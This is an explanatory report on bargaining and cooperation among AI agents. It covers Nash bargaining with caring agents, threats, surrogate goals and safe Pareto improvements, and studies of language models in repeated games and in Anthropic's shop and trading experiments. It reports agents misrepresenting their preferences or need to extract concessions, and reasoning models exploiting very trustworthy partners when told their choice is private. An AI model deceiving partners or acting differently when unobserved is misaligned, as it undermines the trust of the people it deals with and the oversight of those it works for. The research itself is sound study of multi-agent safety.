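Suppose two agents can share one unit of computing time if they agree, and get nothing if they don't. One is selfish. The other has a concern weight of $a$, and its partner knows this. If the caring agent gets a share $x$, its utility is $x + a(1-x)$ and its partner's is $1-x$, so the Nash solution maximises

$$\big(x + a(1-x)\big)(1-x), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x = \frac{1-2a}{2(1-a)}.$$

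For $a$ of one half or more, the formula gives zero or less, and the agent gets nothing.

| Concern weight | Agent's share | Agent's utility | Its utility from an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The caring agent gets less because, if talks fail, it loses both its own share and the value it places on its partner's share, while giving up a unit to its partner lowers its utility by only $1-a$. With a weight of 0.25, it gets a third of the computing time. Its utility is then 0.50, compared with 0.625 under an equal split, so it does badly even by its own standard. This is exploitation in the sense used here, since a selfish agent in its place would have gotten half.

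The utility column shows that the agent's utility stays at 0.50 as its concern for its partner rises to a weight of one half, so the partner gets the whole benefit of that concern. A spiteful agent gets more than half.

Concern does no such harm when both sides care equally. Two agents with the same weight below 1 split the unit evenly. If their weights differ, the one that cares less gets more. For example, an agent with a weight of 0.5 gets a sixth of the unit when it bargains with one whose weight is 0.25.

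### Concern that depends on the offer

Levine's formula, which lowers an agent's concern for selfish partners, solves only part of this problem. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an agent whose altruism coefficient is 0.25 gives a selfish partner a weight of about 0.17. The agent then gets 0.40 of the unit instead of 0.33.

The agent could instead make its concern depend on the deal. Suppose it gives the other side's payoff a weight of 0.25 if it gets at least half itself, and zero otherwise. At the old deal of one third, its utility is then 0.33, and the Nash product is $0.33 \times 0.67 = 0.22$. The product is highest at an equal split, where it is $0.625 \times 0.5 = 0.31$, so maximising it restores the equal split.

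Nash's axioms don't justify this result, though, because they assume that the set of possible utility pairs is convex, meaning that any point on the line between two possible pairs is also possible. The agent's conditional concern breaks this assumption. An equal split gives the agent 0.625 and the partner 0.5, and giving the partner everything gives them 0 and 1. The point halfway between these pairs is 0.3125 for the agent and 0.75 for the partner, but a deal that gives the partner 0.75 gives the agent only 0.25.

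An agent can also abuse this kind of protective condition to demand more than half. If it cares about its partner only when it gets at least 60%, the product is highest when it gets exactly 60%. With a weight of 0.25, this works for any threshold up to two thirds.

Lotteries remove this advantage and make the set convex again. If the two sides can agree to settle by lottery, an agent that insists on half still gets half. One that insists on 60% gets it with probability five sixths and otherwise gets nothing, so it also averages half.

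None of this helps if the partner can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in the ultimatum game, because only a spiteful agent would refuse a small share.

### Hiding concern and overstating need

An agent with a weight of 0.25 has a reason to hide it. If it passes for a selfish agent, it gets half the unit and its utility rises from 0.50 to 0.625. If it passes for an agent with a weight of −0.25, it gets 0.60 of the unit and its utility rises to 0.70. In the externality game, by contrast, a selfish agent gained by passing for a moderate altruist. A developer therefore can't assume that agents will always exaggerate their kindness. Stastny and colleagues also mention well-known obstacles to getting agents to disclose their preferences honestly.

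The same arithmetic implies that people who care about the other side do better by their own standards if they send a selfish agent to negotiate for them.

The selfish side has a reason to exaggerate how much it needs the computing time. Suppose the caring agent values its partner's welfare, and the partner claims to benefit twice as much from each unit as the agent would. If the agent believes this, its weight of 0.25 acts like a weight of 0.5, and the agent gets nothing. If the partner claims to benefit one and a half times as much, the agent gets 0.20. Such a claim would have no effect on a selfish agent, because rescaling the partner's utility doesn't change the Nash solution.

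The partner has to choose its claim carefully, however. If it says instead that it will lose half a unit if the talks fail, the agent's share rises from one third to one half. The claim arouses the agent's concern, but it also makes the partner look desperate for a deal, and the second effect is stronger. An agent that wants to protect itself should therefore be most suspicious of claims about how much good a concession would do.

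### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained small neural networks to negotiate a contract with six optional clauses. Each agent had its own positive and negative values for the clauses, and its best possible contract was worth 12 points. The agents took turns proposing which clauses to include. They reached a deal when one repeated the other's proposal, and the talks failed if there was no deal after 30 proposals.

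Selfish agents were rewarded with their own points. "Prosocial" agents received their own points only if both sides gained and no other contract would have been better for one side without being worse for the other. Otherwise they received a small penalty. Both kinds of agent also received a small penalty when talks failed. A prosocial agent therefore had no concern weight in the usual sense, but it had a reason to look for deals that suited its partner.

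The table gives scores as a fraction of 12 points. The best deals that benefited both sides would have averaged 0.70 per agent.

| First agent and second agent | Talks that ended in a deal | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial and prosocial, trained together | 96% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Selfish and selfish, trained together | 88% | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Selfish and prosocial, trained together | 92% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
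| Selfish and selfish, trained separately | 59% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Selfish and prosocial, trained separately | 90–93% | 0.70–0.75 | 0.44–0.50 |

Selfish agents always outscored prosocial ones, as the Nash solution would suggest. But the last two rows show that, against an unfamiliar selfish agent, a prosocial agent did about as well as a selfish one. Being stubborn wouldn't have helped it much, because two stubborn agents often failed to reach a deal. The Nash solution doesn't account for these failures because it assumes that the two sides always agree.

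Sunder and colleagues also had 38 people negotiate with the agents. The two selfish agents averaged 0.58 and 0.61, barely more than the 0.57 and 0.58 of the two prosocial ones. But the people did much worse against the selfish agents, averaging 0.44 and 0.39, compared with 0.57 and 0.62 against the prosocial ones.

These were small networks exchanging strings of six bits, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current agents. The failure between separately trained selfish agents seems more likely to carry over, since competing companies will also train their agents separately.

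### Reciprocators that disagree about fairness

Talks can fail even if neither side is selfish. Stastny and colleagues studied agents that wanted to cooperate but disagreed about what a fair deal was. In their simplest example, two agents choose between two joint plans and get nothing if they choose differently.

| Both choose | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff | Total | Lower payoff |
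|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Plan S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A coin flip between them | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

An agent that wants the highest total will choose plan B, one that wants to help whoever gets least will choose plan S, and one that maximises the Nash product will choose the coin flip. All three rules are impartial, meaning they would give the same result if the two agents swapped places, so neither side can dismiss the other's rule as mere self-interest.

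In this game, agents with different rules fail to coordinate and get nothing. In a more complex game, they also punish each other. Stastny and colleagues changed the Coins game so that players had to pick up some coins together, while each of the other coins could be taken only by the player of the matching colour. Always collecting the shared coins gave the highest total but benefited one player more, so a fairness-minded agent would sometimes let the other player take a coin of its own colour. An agent that cared only about the total treated this as defection and retaliated, even though its partner was following an impartial rule.

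The agents in these tests used a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat that can aim for any fairness rule. Stastny and colleagues also tested LOLA, which has no explicit rule. Agents trained separately with LOLA cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. In the game with two plans, separate training runs settled on different plans, and the resulting agents failed to cooperate with each other.

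Their remedy is to give each agent a set of acceptable rules instead of one. If a partner appears to be following another rule in the set, the agent picks again from the set, at random or according to its preferences. It punishes only conduct that fits none of the rules. In the two-plan game, such agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common.

However, flexibility also leaves an agent open to exploitation. If the first agent accepts either plan and the second accepts only plan S, they end up with plan S, and the first agent gets 2 instead of 4. The first agent still gains by being flexible, since 2 is better than nothing, but its flexibility lets its partner gain by being rigid. Stastny and colleagues regard this as a basic tradeoff between cooperating reliably and resisting exploitation.

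An agent can limit the damage by accepting only impartial rules. Suppose one plan gives the two agents payoffs of 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11. No impartial rule favours the second plan, so even a flexible agent can refuse it. The method requires each agent to know the other's payoffs, which a partner may misreport.

### Threats against those an agent cares about

An agent that cares about a third party is vulnerable to threats that a selfish agent would ignore. Suppose an agent gives a small supplier's payoff a weight of 0.5. A competitor can spend 1 unit to make the supplier lose 10, and threatens to do so unless the agent pays the competitor 4.

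| What happens | Agent's payoff | Competitor's payoff | Supplier's payoff | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent pays | −4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Agent refuses and the competitor attacks | 0 | −1 | −10 | −5 |

If the agent believes the threat, it prefers to pay. Its concern for the supplier has thus put the supplier in danger, because a selfish agent would refuse, and the competitor, knowing this, would have no reason to make the threat.

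Reciprocity checks don't solve this problem, because the agent already gives no weight to the competitor's payoff, and the supplier has done nothing to lose the agent's concern.

The agent could commit to never paying, which would remove the incentive to make threats. But if the competitor doesn't believe the commitment, or has already committed to attacking, the supplier loses 10. Threats also remain attractive even if they rarely work, because a competitor that always carries them out gains on average if the agent pays more than one time in five.

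### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal a principal gives its agent to redirect threats toward something harmless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The Center is a research organisation where Oesterheld worked at the time.

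In the example, the principal could make its agent consider it just as bad for the competitor to burn 1 unit of its own money as to attack the supplier. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead. The agent responds as it would have to the original threat, so the competitor is just as likely to get paid. If the agent refuses, the competitor burns 1 unit and the supplier loses nothing.

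If the agent gives in half the time, the competitor expects to gain 1.5 units with either threat, but the surrogate goal reduces the supplier's expected loss from 5 units to 0. The agent still gives up 2 units on average, so a surrogate goal prevents the damage from failed threats but doesn't prevent extortion.

The competitor must lose as much by carrying out the surrogate threat as it would by carrying out the original one. If burning 0.2 units were enough, the competitor would benefit from making threats as long as the agent gave in about one time in twenty, and the agent could expect more threats.

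If the costs are equal, however, the competitor has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) suggests making the agent less likely to give in to the original threat. This could backfire if the competitor hasn't heard of the surrogate goal, because the agent would then refuse more threats that do real harm. Alternatively, the agent could care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one, so that the competitor would gain a little by switching to the harmless threat.

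The competitor also has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money. Oesterheld and colleagues point out two advantages of surrogate goals over other commitments. A surrogate goal doesn't make the threatener worse off, as a policy of never paying would, and the principal doesn't need to estimate how likely the threat was in the first place.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A safe one is a change to how agents bargain that does this whatever their original strategies were.

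In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine players who send representatives to play a game for them. The players can limit which strategies the representatives use and tell them to value the outcomes differently than the players do. In the example, the new instructions replace the attack on the supplier with burning money and tell the agent to treat burning money as just as bad as the attack.

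The argument that this is safe relies on the two games having the same structure. To the representatives, the new game is the old one with different labels, so they should play it the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this as a formal assumption about the games that remain after removing every strategy that is always worse than another. Each outcome of the old game then corresponds to one in the new game, so one only has to check that no outcome has become worse for anyone and that at least one has become better, without predicting how often the agent will give in. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an outsider who has to choose which of two games other people will play.

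In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let representatives play a "token game" that has the same structure as the original game but no direct consequences. The players commit in advance to real actions that depend on how the token game ends. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or exchange payments with an outside party, as with insurance. They report that these additions did much better than earlier methods in their experiments.

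Renegotiation is another kind of safe Pareto improvement. The agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they replace the conflict with something less destructive. In the earlier example of a war over territory, the strong country expected 0.6 from fighting and its opponent expected 0.2. If they held a lottery with the same odds as the war, they would expect 0.7 and 0.3.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3 respectively, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. A renegotiation program first works out what the two assistants' original programs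 would do. If they would clash, and both sides propose the same replacement outcome, it plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise, it does what its original program would have done. If the original programs would clash and both assistants propose the third slot, each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

### When a partner would agree

A change that would leave everyone better off if everyone adopted it may still fail, because each side has to want to adopt it. In a research agenda on the subject, Center on Long-Term Risk researchers describe three ways this can go wrong. An agent may fear that partners who accept the change will bargain harder, or that partners who reject it will. The two sides may also insist on different improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem.

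The threat example shows why a partner might worry about harder bargaining. Once the competitor can only burn its own money, the agent's principal loses nothing when the agent refuses, so the principal would like the agent to refuse every time. But the competitor would then expect to lose 1 unit per threat instead of gaining 1.5, so it would go back to threatening the supplier. Over time, developers whose agents have surrogate goals may also choose tougher agents without deciding to break the arrangement.

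The agenda considers two conditions that a partner might require. The first, "participation independence", is that an agent makes the same demands whether or not its partner accepts the change. The second, "foreknowledge independence", is stricter and requires the agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its partner would refuse. An agent that demands 60% of a resource from every partner, but would have demanded 50% if it had expected no protection from conflict, meets the first condition but fails the second. Researchers haven't settled whether partners need the second.

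If partners do need it, the order of decisions matters. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal and then chooses its demands still stands to lose something it values if a threat is carried out, whereas a principal that decides on a surrogate goal and then chooses the demands has nothing at stake.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player prefers a program that can renegotiate, under certain assumptions about what the players believe. The main one is that partners won't punish a player for being willing to renegotiate. They also find a minimum payoff each player should be willing to renegotiate to. It is the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome (one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). In the scheduling game, the minimum is 1 for each player.

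The minimum is acceptable because it gives a partner no more than the partner would get if the other side surrendered completely. A partner therefore has no reason to cause a conflict to reach it. However, the minimum doesn't help two agents dividing a unit of computing time, since one efficient outcome gives an agent nothing, which is also what it gets if talks fail. The result is useful mainly when conflict is worse than giving in, as in a war.

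These proofs assume that both sides commit at the same time and can verify exactly how the other's program would have responded to different programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda lists both assumptions as open problems. It also reports that one of the programs in the 2024 paper offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, which gives partners a reason to bargain harder. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, though the researchers haven't confirmed it formally.

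### Surrogate goals in language-model agents

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with an ordinary threat and a matching surrogate threat. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to pay for spreading rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of money. They also used a third, pointless threat to check that the agent hadn't started giving in to any threat at all.

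A perfect surrogate goal would make an agent exactly as likely to give in to the surrogate threat as it had been to the ordinary one. To measure this, the researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario from models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They first had to adjust the basic instructions, because some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

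They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on example responses, so that it would react to both kinds of threats in the same way. The third divided the task into steps, each in a separate conversation:

1. The model decides whether the situation contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the situation with the corresponding ordinary threat.
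3. The model responds to the rewritten situation without seeing the original.

The fourth method added fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

Separating the conversations matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. The same temptation makes a partner distrust surrogate goals. In the third step, the model doesn't know that the threat is a surrogate, so it can't bargain harder for that reason.

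Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, with the three-step method a close second. The simple prompt did much worse. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats when using the three-step method, which left usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The researchers also checked for side effects, since an agent that treats burning money as bad might try to prevent it even when nobody is making a threat. They wrote 1,216 situations without threats and measured how much each method changed the models' choices. The three-step method changed the probability of preventing the burning by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when models could reason before answering and by more than 10 when they couldn't. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's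 scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's scores.

The three-step method seems best overall because it leaves an agent's behaviour almost unchanged when there is no surrogate threat. The models are several generations old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes when detecting and rewriting threats.

The experiments don't show whether surrogate goals would work against a real opponent, because no agent in them chose which threat to make or had to decide whether the surrogate goal was genuine. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

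The scenarios also offered only two responses, giving in or refusing. A real business could answer a hostile advertising campaign with its own advertisements, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be when a competitor threatens to burn its own money.

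## How language-model agents treat partners who do not reciprocate

How a language model treats a partner depends on its training, its instructions and what it knows about the partner. Most models have no fixed rule for when to stop cooperating, so researchers have to measure their behavior, usually by having them play a small game with a partner that sometimes defects.

In an early test in 2023, Steve Phelps and Yvan Russell found that GPT-3.5 adapted poorly when its instructions made cooperation conditional on what its partner did. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 cooperated more than people do and were slow to retaliate against partners that defected only occasionally. In other experiments, by contrast, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after a single defection by its partner, even if the partner went back to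 cooperating.

### Generous and extortionate partners

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured how well five small open models tell good partners from bad ones. Two are instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions and answer more or less directly. The other three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Each model played a 30-round repeated prisoner's dilemma 50 times against each of four programmed partners. In each round, both players score 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. Two of the partners use extortion strategies like those described earlier. The harsher one opens by defecting and never cooperates in the round after the model defects. After the model cooperates, this partner cooperates 69% of the time if it also cooperated in that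 round and 54% of the time if it defected. The two generous partners open by cooperating, keep cooperating as long as the model does, and sometimes cooperate even after the model defects.

Jung and colleagues use two measures:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{cooperate} \mid \text{generous partner}) - P(\text{cooperate} \mid \text{extortionate partner})$$

$$\text{drop} = P(\text{cooperate} \mid \text{both cooperated}) - P(\text{cooperate} \mid \text{only the model cooperated})$$

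The second measure is how much less often the model cooperates after a betrayal than after a round of mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on this measure, and a constant defector scores 0. An unconditional cooperator scores 0 on both measures.

| Model | Kind | Gap | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 0.02 | 0.09 |
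| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Qwen's cooperation rate was 0.93 lower after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, so it must have cooperated after at least 93% of mutually cooperative rounds and at most 7% of betrayals. It therefore retaliated almost as reliably as tit-for-tat. Llama was more likely to cooperate after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, and it cooperated more with extortioners than with generous partners. Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models comply passively and are easy to exploit, while reasoning models retaliate but chase short-term gains. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on five models, one of which (Olmo) doesn't fit the pattern.

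The measures also favour behaviour that does not maximize a model's score. Against the harsher extortioner, a model that always cooperates averages about 1.9 points per round in the long run, while the extortioner gets about 3.7. A model that always defects gets 1. As with the extortioner described earlier, a model that gives in is therefore not being exploited, and holding out against a fixed program only lowers the model's score. The reasoning models' games with extortioners did end up close to mutual defection. Llama cooperated less with generous partners than with extortioners, although cooperating earns the most with both, so its behaviour was not a clever response to the payoffs.

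In its written reasoning, Qwen often calculated the expected score for a single round, where defecting always wins, and ignored the effect on later rounds. This may explain why it sometimes defected on generous partners. Jung and colleagues then added a one-sentence reminder to the prompt that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. Qwen's gap rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous partners. The paper's summary compares this 0.80 with 0.29, the average for all three reasoning models, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The reminder did little for Llama, whose gap went from −0.12 to −0.10.

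In a separate test, the models met strangers for a single round and saw each stranger's reputation score, from −5 to +5. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. Models that hardly react to a betrayal may therefore still respond to a reputation score. When the models were told that nobody would learn of their choice, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a score of +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues interpret this small difference as a tendency to exploit very trustworthy partners in private.

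In another experiment, two of the five copies of a model in a group were instructed to keep cooperating and to forgive defections quickly. The other three copies then cooperated about 9 points more among reasoning models, but about 10 points less among instruction-tuned models.

### Which models defect first

Larger commercial models differ just as much. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models played against other models and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and constant defection. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated in ten-round games.

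| Model | Overall, in the prisoner's dilemma | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Under 2.7% | Under 2.7% |

GPT-5 Nano defects first with almost every partner. Gemini 3 Pro usually starts by cooperating but always defects in the last round, when its partner can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperates more often than not in that round, so a partner that knows this can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth at little risk. According to Affonso, people cooperate in 10 to 20% of last rounds in comparable games.

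The overall cooperation rates are averages across many kinds of partner, so a high rate doesn't prove that a model is easy to exploit. Affonso gives one example that suggests it may be, in which Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both cooperated again after a partner had defected twice in a row. Claude's stated reason was that cooperation would benefit both sides in the long run. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may just not reason backward from the last round.

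Stronger models don't consistently cooperate more or less than weaker ones. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models 69 to 72%. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, far more than the smaller GPT-5 Mini (6%) and GPT-5 Nano. Across generations, cooperation fell from 50% (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% among OpenAI's smallest models but rose from 8% to 57% among Google's Flash models. A model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size or generation. A firm that replaces its agent's model with a newer one could therefore unintentionally turn a cooperator into a defector.

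*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for models from some of the same developers. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in games where the players met only once. All the recent models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and scored less than it would have if everyone had defected.

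The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, while the sample prompt in Affonso's paper gives the rules and payoffs but no goal. A model playing a single round also has no later rounds to consider, although the same is true in the last round of ten.

### What gets models to cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues wanted to know which arrangements would make cooperation worthwhile for selfish models. They used four games:

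- a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2;
- a public goods game with three players;
- a trust game, where one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns;
- the traveller's dilemma, where two players each name a price from $2 to $5, both receive the lower price, and the player who named the higher one pays the other $2.

The models played each game under several arrangements. With repetition, they had an 80% chance after each round of playing the same partner again. With reputation, they met a new partner each round and saw what it had done in its last three rounds. A fuller version also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done. With mediation, players could let a mediator move for them according to a plan everyone knew, such as cooperating only if every player delegates. With contracts, they could agree on payments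 that depended on what each player did. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

The table gives average payoffs over the four games, where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
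|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players can reach full cooperation under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation, though universal defection remains an equilibrium. The models did best with mediation and contracts, which deal with a defector before anyone moves. Under repetition, a player can respond only after it has lost something. Repetition recovered 77% of the possible gain in the two-player prisoner's dilemma but only 33% in the three-player public goods game, perhaps because a player who stops contributing to a common pool also punishes those who did contribute.

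Even with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.85 points in the public goods game, less than the 1 point each player gets if all defect. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. The size of Claude's loss is very uncertain, because they ran each combination of models only three times and its average has an error of 0.62.

The models used reputation poorly. When a partner had no record, all except the Gemini models defected in at least half of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected first in these games even when they were likely to meet the same partner again. In the reputation condition, the models retaliated against 80 to 100% of partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with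 partners that had no record, which is inconsistent with reciprocity.

The fuller record lowered cooperation, even though it shows which defections were justified. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models handle long histories badly, and *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer recall can erode a model's intention to cooperate, though not in every model. With a short memory, Llama 4 Scout reasoned only that a defection might bring retaliation in the next round. With 80 rounds in view, it recognised a stable pattern of cooperation and named tit-for-tat as the strategy to follow.

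### Partners that give nothing and partners that give too much

A model can look cooperative with copies of itself because it follows a fixed habit, regardless of what its partners do. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested for this with a game about a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per player, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with a probability that the experimenters set.

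In one set of games, a model played with five programmed partners. If the partners never contribute, the model can't reach the target alone. If they always contribute the maximum, they reach it without the model. Either way, the model keeps the most units by contributing nothing. The table shows how many units each model contributed per game and, in brackets, how many of those it contributed after the outcome was certain.

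| Model | Partners never contribute | Partners always contribute 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 (0.1) | 15.3 (1.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 (0.0) | 4.5 (0.0) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 (0.2) | 10.9 (0.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 (12.1) | 20.4 (8.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 (11.1) | 32.9 (16.2) |

The models didn't know that their partners were following a script, so it made sense to contribute something at first. Claude, GPT and Gemini stopped once they could see that the target was out of reach. Qwen and Grok kept paying into a hopeless pool, and Qwen contributed more with partners that gave nothing than it did in groups of its own copies. This is waste and not exploitation, since nobody gets the money. (The prompt didn't display the running total, so some contributions to a pool that was already full may have been arithmetic errors.)

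Exploitation did appear when different models played together. Grok contributed far more than its share, and most models contributed less as the number of Grok players in the group rose. With five Grok players in its group, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units. All players in a group face the same catastrophe, so a player that contributes less than another always has an expected payoff at least as high. Every other model ended with more than Grok.

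In groups made up of its own copies, Qwen usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. When the pool was one round short of the target, Qwen skipped its final contribution 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Retaliation doesn't work against a partner that defects only at the end, but a group can protect itself by contributing more than it needs, as groups of Claude Haiku did.

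Huynh and colleagues also tested whether the contributions reflected concern for others. When the risk of catastrophe is zero, contributing helps nobody, yet four of the five models still contributed about as much as usual. At zero risk, Claude Haiku contributed 18 units and Gemini 19.9 under neutral wording. When the prompt added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, these contributions fell to 0.3 and 1.4, while Grok's barely changed. At higher risks, most models still contributed roughly an equal share even with the added sentence. When asked separately, several could correctly identify which choice paid more on average, but this didn't change how they played.

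If developers copied whichever model earned the most, the result would depend on the number of agents. In a simulated population of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed the least relative to its partners. At a 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if developers chose models at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. In the externality game, selection also favoured selfish agents when the population was small.

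### Comparisons with people

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human cooperation experiment with nine open models in place of the people. Each player has a fixed set of neighbours and either cooperates with all of them or defects against all of them. Two cooperating neighbours get 7 units each, a defector gets 10 from a cooperating neighbour, and every other payoff is 0.

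The models differed widely, and a version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average. On a regular grid, people cooperated 37% of the time and Llama 29%, and in both cases cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Individual cooperation rates varied much more among people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, than among copies of Llama, with 7.

People and Llama also reciprocated differently. People became steadily more likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours did, though the pattern depended on whether they had just cooperated or defected themselves. Llama often reacted more sharply to its neighbours. After it had defected, its response on the grid was the opposite of people's. After it had cooperated, its cooperation rate differed from theirs by an average of 39 percentage points. Testing an agent only on group averages would not reveal these differences.

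The experiment can't measure exploitation. A player gets 0 from a defecting neighbour whether it cooperates or defects, so an agent that never retaliated would lose nothing.

People also treat machines differently from other people. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus et al., 2021) reports nine experiments in which participants played economic games with either a person or an AI agent. Participants returned the AI's cooperation less than a person's and took advantage of it more. Distrust can't explain this, since they expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person. A developer who set an agent's opening generosity from data on how people treat each other would therefore make it too generous to human partners.

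### Shops and negotiations

Real customers have exploited the same weakness with money at stake. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes a month in 2025 when Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a self-service shop in its San Francisco office. The model gave discounts and sold goods for less than it had paid. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

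For the second phase, Anthropic added another AI agent as "CEO" to set business goals and approve strategy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but calls the results mixed. Anthropic describes the project as a free-form experiment, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the CEO agent caused.

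A careless negotiator can also give away information. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude agents traded goods with each other, one agent offered $3 for 19 ping pong balls and said in the same message that the person it was buying for had allowed it to spend up to $5. A seller could have used this to ask for more.

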